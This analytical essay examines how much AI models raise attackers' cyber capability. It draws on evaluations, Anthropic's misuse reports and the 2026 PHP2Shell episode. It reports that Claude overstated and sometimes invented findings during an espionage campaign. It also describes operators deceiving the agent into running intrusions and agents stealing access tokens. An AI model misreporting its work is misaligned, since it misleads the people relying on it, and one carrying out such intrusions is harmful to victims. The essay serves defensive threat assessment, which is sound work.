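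Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI found no notable increase in phishing reports for 2023, even though language models write fluent emails and ChatGPT had been released in November 2022. Another count of phishing fell suddenly in 2023, and the group that compiled it attributed the drop to the closure of a service offering free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited attackers, though they acknowledge that criminals may have been slow to adopt AI.

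Fluency may even be the wrong thing to test. Some scammers deliberately write implausible emails so that only the most gullible people reply. A more convincing email would waste their time by drawing replies from people who would later see through the scam.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also asked three chatbots 100 technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask. The chatbots agreed to help at least 90 per cent of the time, and their accuracy ranged from 33 to 55 per cent. The researchers still judged the risk from these 2024 chatbots to be moderate, because the help sped up familiar work but did not allow complete novices to carry out whole attacks. The researchers warned that more attackers might adopt agents once building one no longer took great skill. The retest by Sperisen and colleagues, which used an ordinary coding agent, suggests that great skill is no longer needed.

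The best reply to their critique is that a model's capability limits what it can contribute to an attack, and that evaluators can measure capability early. If a model cannot help with any part of an attack, it does not matter how many criminals want to use it. Evidence about adoption and damage arrives only after attacks have begun. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) accepts that the number and willingness of attackers matter, but argues that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk.

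*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) turns this reply into a formal argument. A developer identifies the easiest ways a model could cause unacceptable harm and chooses tasks that represent them. If the model cannot do those tasks, the developer argues that the risk is acceptable.

This argument depends on the quality of the tests. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities, because the size of the elicitation gap is uncertain. The problem is smaller for misuse, since evaluators need to consider only what human attackers could get from the model. The tests also have to measure how much a model helps with individual stages. A model that failed at a complete attack could still raise a person's chance of completing the three-stage chain from 0.144 to 0.576 by helping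 with the second stage.

The upper limit was most reassuring when models failed the tests. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have since completed UK AISI's hardest range, so the limit no longer rules out attacks on networks without active defenders. The main unknowns for such networks are now the ones Lukošiūtė and Swanda wanted evaluators to study, such as who will use the models and how much damage they could do. Capability tests can still give early warning about better-defended targets.

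### Phase, cost or kind of knowledge

An evaluation is most useful when it is divided by attack phase, because defenders can act on results that show where attacks fail. For example, a company that learns that AI has made reconnaissance easier can publish less about its staff and systems. A high score for procedural knowledge would not show the company what to change.

Evaluators also have to specify the attacker. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, imagine software developers who attack the critical infrastructure where they work. They already know the site and how to program, so help with either adds little. The important test is whether AI could help them move through the internal network undetected. An outsider might need help much earlier in the attack. Gekker and colleagues recommend testing abilities that remove an attacker's bottlenecks, do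 the hardest parts of the work or allow attacks on a much larger scale.

Measuring the time and other resources an attacker spends is most useful within each phase. Evaluators need both this measurement and the success rate, with and without AI, for the same kind of attacker. Success rates alone would not show that an expert used AI to finish a week's work in an hour, and measuring only experts' resources would overlook a novice who could not do the work at all without AI.

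It is harder to divide tasks mainly by the kind of knowledge they require, because most require both facts and skill. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), which helps developers decide what a model should refuse, rates how far a request would advance an attack. Its separate rating for technical complexity covers skills and knowledge together.

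The distinction between declarative and procedural knowledge can help evaluators work out why attackers fail at a particular stage. In the three-stage chain, attackers might have only a 0.2 chance at the second stage because they lack a fact, which a document or a chatbot could quickly supply. If they lack skill, explanations would help them slowly, but an agent might do the work for them at once. If they lack money for equipment, neither explanations nor an agent would help much. The risk model contains the same 0.2 in all three cases. To find the cause, evaluators would have to give similar groups of people a document, a chatbot or an agent and see which one raised the figure.

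## What observed attacks show

Investigators of a real attack can often establish who carried it out, what the attackers took and which parts of the work they gave to an AI model. But nobody can rerun the attack without the model, so investigators can't establish what the same people would have done without it.

Reports of observed attacks cover only some attacks. A victim may never notice a failed attempt. An AI company can see failed attempts on its own service, but it often can't see what happened on the victim's network, and it can't see attackers who use another company's model. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse.

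Suppose 1,000 novices use AI to attack companies and 5 succeed, while 20 experts do the same and 10 succeed. Reports of successful attacks would feature twice as many experts as novices and leave out the 995 novices who failed. A reader could wrongly conclude that few novices try, or that those who try usually succeed.

### Borrowed skill before AI

Attackers relied on other people's skill long before language models existed. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, a July 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, the security writer Bruce Schneier argues that skill and ability were the same thing for most of history and that computers have separated them. In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier thinks this was partly bravado, but any such attack would have taken skill. The attackers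 experts mocked as "script kiddies" understood little about computers and ran tools that others had written. As those tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew, and Schneier expects AI to increase it much further.

Criminals could also buy what they couldn't do themselves. Some rented ransomware from its developers in return for a share of the ransom. Others bought access to networks that someone else had already broken into. Anthropic notes that this trade is older than AI. In an early forecast, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected criminal and commercial markets to spread AI-enabled capability too.

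Schneier worries mainly about who gains the ability. Any doctor knows how to poison someone, but he thinks murderous doctors are rare because long training also instils a moral code. One reader of his blog replied that training also weeds out people who can't control their impulses. In either case, a tool that lets people skip the training removes a safeguard, although Schneier offers no data on how much that safeguard matters.

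If script kiddies used AI agents, more of them would mean more successful attacks, because an agent may try something different on each attempt. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, finished the cyber range The Last Ones on some attempts and failed on others. Another reader objected that the number of script kiddies doesn't matter, since a defence that stops one of them stops them all. This is right if they all run the same fixed tool.

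How much an agent can take over depends on what the work consists of. Drawing on their interviews with professional penetration testers, Happe and Cito (2025) conclude in *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* that much of the job is matching patterns. More than 90 per cent of the world's thousand largest companies manage their user accounts with the same Microsoft product, so testers keep finding the same configuration mistakes. Practitioners also said that they apply what they learn from CTFs to real systems.

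This recognition resembles the condition-action rules in Anderson's theory of skill. An experienced tester sees a familiar weakness and knows what to try next. A model can learn many such pairings from published accounts of past attacks, which may be why Happe and Cito found models so effective. But their interviews were about the everyday work of authorised testers, which doesn't involve looking for entirely new kinds of weakness, hiding from the police or selling what they find.

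### An espionage campaign run largely by an agent

Happe and Cito reviewed AI companies' reports of misuse in 2025 and found attackers using models to look things up, write deceptive messages and debug malicious software. The attackers worked faster but did not invent new methods. A few months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a group that had handed most of an attack to an agent.

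Anthropic detected a cyberattack campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, from surveying targets to sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. They also decided when to move from surveying a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. Anthropic puts the number of critical human decisions at perhaps four to six per campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack.

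Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The figure of 80 to 90 per cent measures the amount of work the agent did, not its difficulty. If the remaining 10 to 20 per cent required an expert, a novice with the same agent would still fail. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some support to this view in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, saying that the hardest part was building the framework that directed Claude, and that people had built it.

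Klein also estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI. A state can usually find ten skilled people, so this looks more like throughput uplift than capability uplift. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) similarly noted that state hackers had long had the upper hand without AI. The case is good evidence that an agent could do much of a real intrusion in 2025, but not that its operators lacked the skill to do it themselves.

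Outside experts had little evidence to check the account against. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces of the attack and that the methods were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Klein replied that the company had shared such traces privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, wrote that nobody outside could tell which tasks AI had sped up and which the attackers could have done with standard tools. Her objection limits what the case shows about uplift, but it casts less doubt on the finding that the agent did the work, which is consistent with what models have since done on UK AISI's ranges.

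### Who used AI in 2026

Anthropic found similar methods among a wider range of attackers between December 2025 and August 2026. The table covers five of its cases.

| Operators | Work they delegated | What people still did | What went wrong for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Russian-speaking group linked to state espionage | Sending deceptive emails, maintaining malicious software, organising stolen data | Chose targets and refined the agents' instructions | Security products detected some of the software, which agents then had to rebuild |
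| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Surveying targets and searching for unknown vulnerabilities | Developed the system, used its results and took part in intrusions | A month of searching in one workflow produced over a dozen findings that were only possible vulnerabilities |
| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Finding and testing stolen credentials, extracting data | Set the goals and demanded money | One operator exposed his own servers and accounts |
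| A Russian-speaking extortionist | Surveying and attacking websites and AI companies | Chose targets and set the limits of each attack | Every attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model failed |
| A lone French-speaking activist | Surveying targets, writing software, processing stolen data | Chose political targets | Anthropic confirmed access to only 14 of 42 targets |

The cases only partly support Anthropic's conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeated the claim that AI has removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals, but most of the operators had relevant experience. Both undergraduates were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive operations at another. The extortionist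 had broken into hotel booking and financial platforms before targeting AI companies. Anthropic doesn't say how skilled the activist was before using Claude.

The ShinyHunters affiliates provide the best evidence that agents can make up for missing skill. Anthropic says they often gave an agent a general goal and may not have understood the systems it was attacking. In one case, agents did nearly all the work of stealing more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. These tokens let their holder into an account without a password. But the affiliates already knew how to find valuable data and extort its owners. Their success shows that experienced criminals can use agents to attack systems they may not understand, but it doesn't show that a beginner could do the same.

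Several of the most serious break-ins that Anthropic describes came from operations in which a person directed every step, so giving more work to an agent did not always cause more harm. All the cyber operations used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models rather than the stronger Mythos or Fable models, so the cases may understate what an attacker with the best models could do. They may also overrepresent careless attackers, since they include only attackers Anthropic caught.

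### Whether attackers still need skill

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed a larger and less selective set of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk by adding up ratings of the attacker, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm.

Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, which means differences in skill accounted for roughly 8 per cent of the variation. Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration, meaning how attackers arrange for AI to link the stages of an attack, has replaced technical skill as what separates high-risk from low-risk attackers.

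The score measures how concerning an account is, and Guru and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict success, so it can't show whether unskilled attackers succeed as often as skilled ones. Orchestration can also require much technical skill, as Klein's account of the espionage campaign shows. It now requires less, because anyone can download a framework for running attack agents. The extortionist and the activist both used public frameworks, so, like the script kiddies, they could download some of what the espionage group had to build.

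About 69 per cent of the banned attackers used Claude to develop tools, mainly malicious software, while only 6.5 per cent used it to move from one machine to another inside a network. Those who did the latter had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, though part of the difference may be because the scoring gave such activities extra weight. People who used only the chatbot had scores similar to those who used Claude Code, so access to an agent did not by itself distinguish the riskiest accounts.

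The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Better detection may explain some of the rise, but Guru and colleagues also found more low-skilled and moderately skilled attackers using Claude during live operations.

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen more such attacks since September 2026 and that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents involving attack agents. One framework was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October. According to the NCSC, the agents are fast, thorough and cheap, but they exploit only familiar weaknesses and are easy to detect. The agency didn't say how skilled the people using them were, so its observations could reflect novices gaining a new ability, experienced attackers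 doing more of what they already did, or both.

The NCSC issued a stronger warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, on 1 December 2026. It was responding to the two Astra models' success on UK AISI's Zero Energy range rather than to a particular attack. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet basic security standards. The NCSC added that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, and that defenders could probably detect such attacks. It expects open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027.

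The warning is compatible with Klein's view that the 2025 campaign needed skilled people. Public frameworks have since replaced some of the engineering that his team observed, and newer models can do more without help. People still choose targets, review results and decide what to do with stolen data. Reviewing results takes technical skill when a model fabricates them, but someone with a grievance may need no such skill to choose a target. None of the cases above clearly shows a novice carrying out a sophisticated attack, so the claim that novices can do so still rests mainly on tests such as RAND's retest with an agent.

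### Limits other than knowledge

Even someone who has every fact and skill an attack requires may not attack, because he doesn't expect it to pay. A simple formula shows why:

expected profit = chance of success × payoff − cost of the attack − chance of arrest × cost of arrest

Suppose an attack has a 2 per cent chance of earning $50,000, or $1,000 on average. If it takes $1,500 of labour, the attacker can expect to lose money even if he ignores the risk of arrest. If an AI agent cuts the labour cost to $200, he can expect to gain $800. But if he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arrest and would pay $1 million to avoid prison, that risk is equivalent to another $1,000 in costs, and he can expect to lose $200. The risk of arrest can therefore deter him even after AI has made the labour affordable.

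Anthropic similarly argues that AI lowers the cost of attacks but leaves the payoffs largely unchanged. Targets that were not worth an attacker's time may become worthwhile, even if the attacker is no more skilled than before.

Attackers also need a way in. Most of the ShinyHunters affiliates' intrusions began with stolen credentials, such as passwords and the keys that let programs use a service. An attacker with a working password doesn't have to break through the outer defences. Passwords are facts, but each is specific to one victim, so textbooks and a model's training data won't normally contain them.

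Running an attack also takes servers, accounts and computing power. The French-speaking activist ran a campaign for a month using stolen keys to AI services, so the keys' owners paid for the computation and appeared to be responsible for the activity. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, suggested that a cost in the tens of thousands of dollars might discourage attackers from using AI for whole attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168, though a real company's network would usually be larger. Cost is therefore unlikely to deter a determined attacker for long.

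An agent that is very good at breaking into networks can still leave its user with stolen data he can't sell. The Russian-speaking extortionist took about 26 gigabytes from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, but Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid. Across Anthropic's cases, people remained heavily involved in turning access into money, which may require contacts, a credible threat and a way to receive the payment.

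AI can make arrest either more or less likely. Stolen keys helped hide the activist, but Anthropic traced the Chinese-speaking group to a particular city, and identified two members as students, from its records of how customers use Claude. The company shared intelligence from its cases with the authorities. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own computer leaves no such records with an AI company. Nobody knows how many people the fear of arrest deters, since people who decide not to attack don't appear in incident reports.

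Many attackers don't need new capabilities because they can still exploit old weaknesses. By September 2026, Sanabria had seen no increase in attacks on previously unknown vulnerabilities. His best guess was that flaws several years old were keeping criminals "well fed". This fits the NCSC's observation that attack agents exploit only familiar weaknesses. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers were fixing far more vulnerabilities, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them. If finding vulnerabilities had been the main bottleneck, attacks should have risen as AI made vulnerabilities easier to find, though perhaps after a delay.

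Criminals have little need to find new weaknesses while easy targets remain. If companies fixed their old weaknesses, criminals would have to find new ones, and a model's skill at finding them would matter more. Sanabria expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can reliably carry out an entire attack, because they prefer whatever earns money with the least work.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

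Two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, test these explanations. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers found several concerning bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif used AI to help turn them into working attacks, which it reported to the organisation that maintains PHP. The earlier researchers knew about the problem but not how to exploit it. Calif's team worked that out, but its members were security specialists, so their success is little evidence of what a novice could have done with the same AI.

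*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers first tried to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before the patches were released, and that mass activity began shortly after the release. By 22 October, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attempts, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026; the BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency), although many people had feared that attackers would take over a large share of the web before its owners could install the patches.

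The first confirmed successful attacks were on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. On 28 October, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that hackers linked to China had attacked targets in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls, devices that control traffic into a network. One victim was a network linked to the US government. Two days later, Whittaker wrote that the feared wave of mass hacks had been largely averted, but warned that the trouble was not over. By 3 December, the debate had shifted to whether the industry had overreacted, which *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) examined.

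The millions of failed attempts may mean that attackers had the facts but lacked the skill to use them, and the BSI's finding that the flaws were harder to exploit than expected supports that reading. But a single automated program can make a million attempts, so the count isn't a measure of how many people tried or how much they knew. Defenders also acted unusually fast, taking sites offline, limiting access to them or installing patches within days, so even skilled attackers would have found fewer targets. Criminals with easier ways to make money may not have tried very hard. The hackers who reached the government-linked network apparently had ties to a state, and such groups usually have skill, time and little reason to fear arrest.
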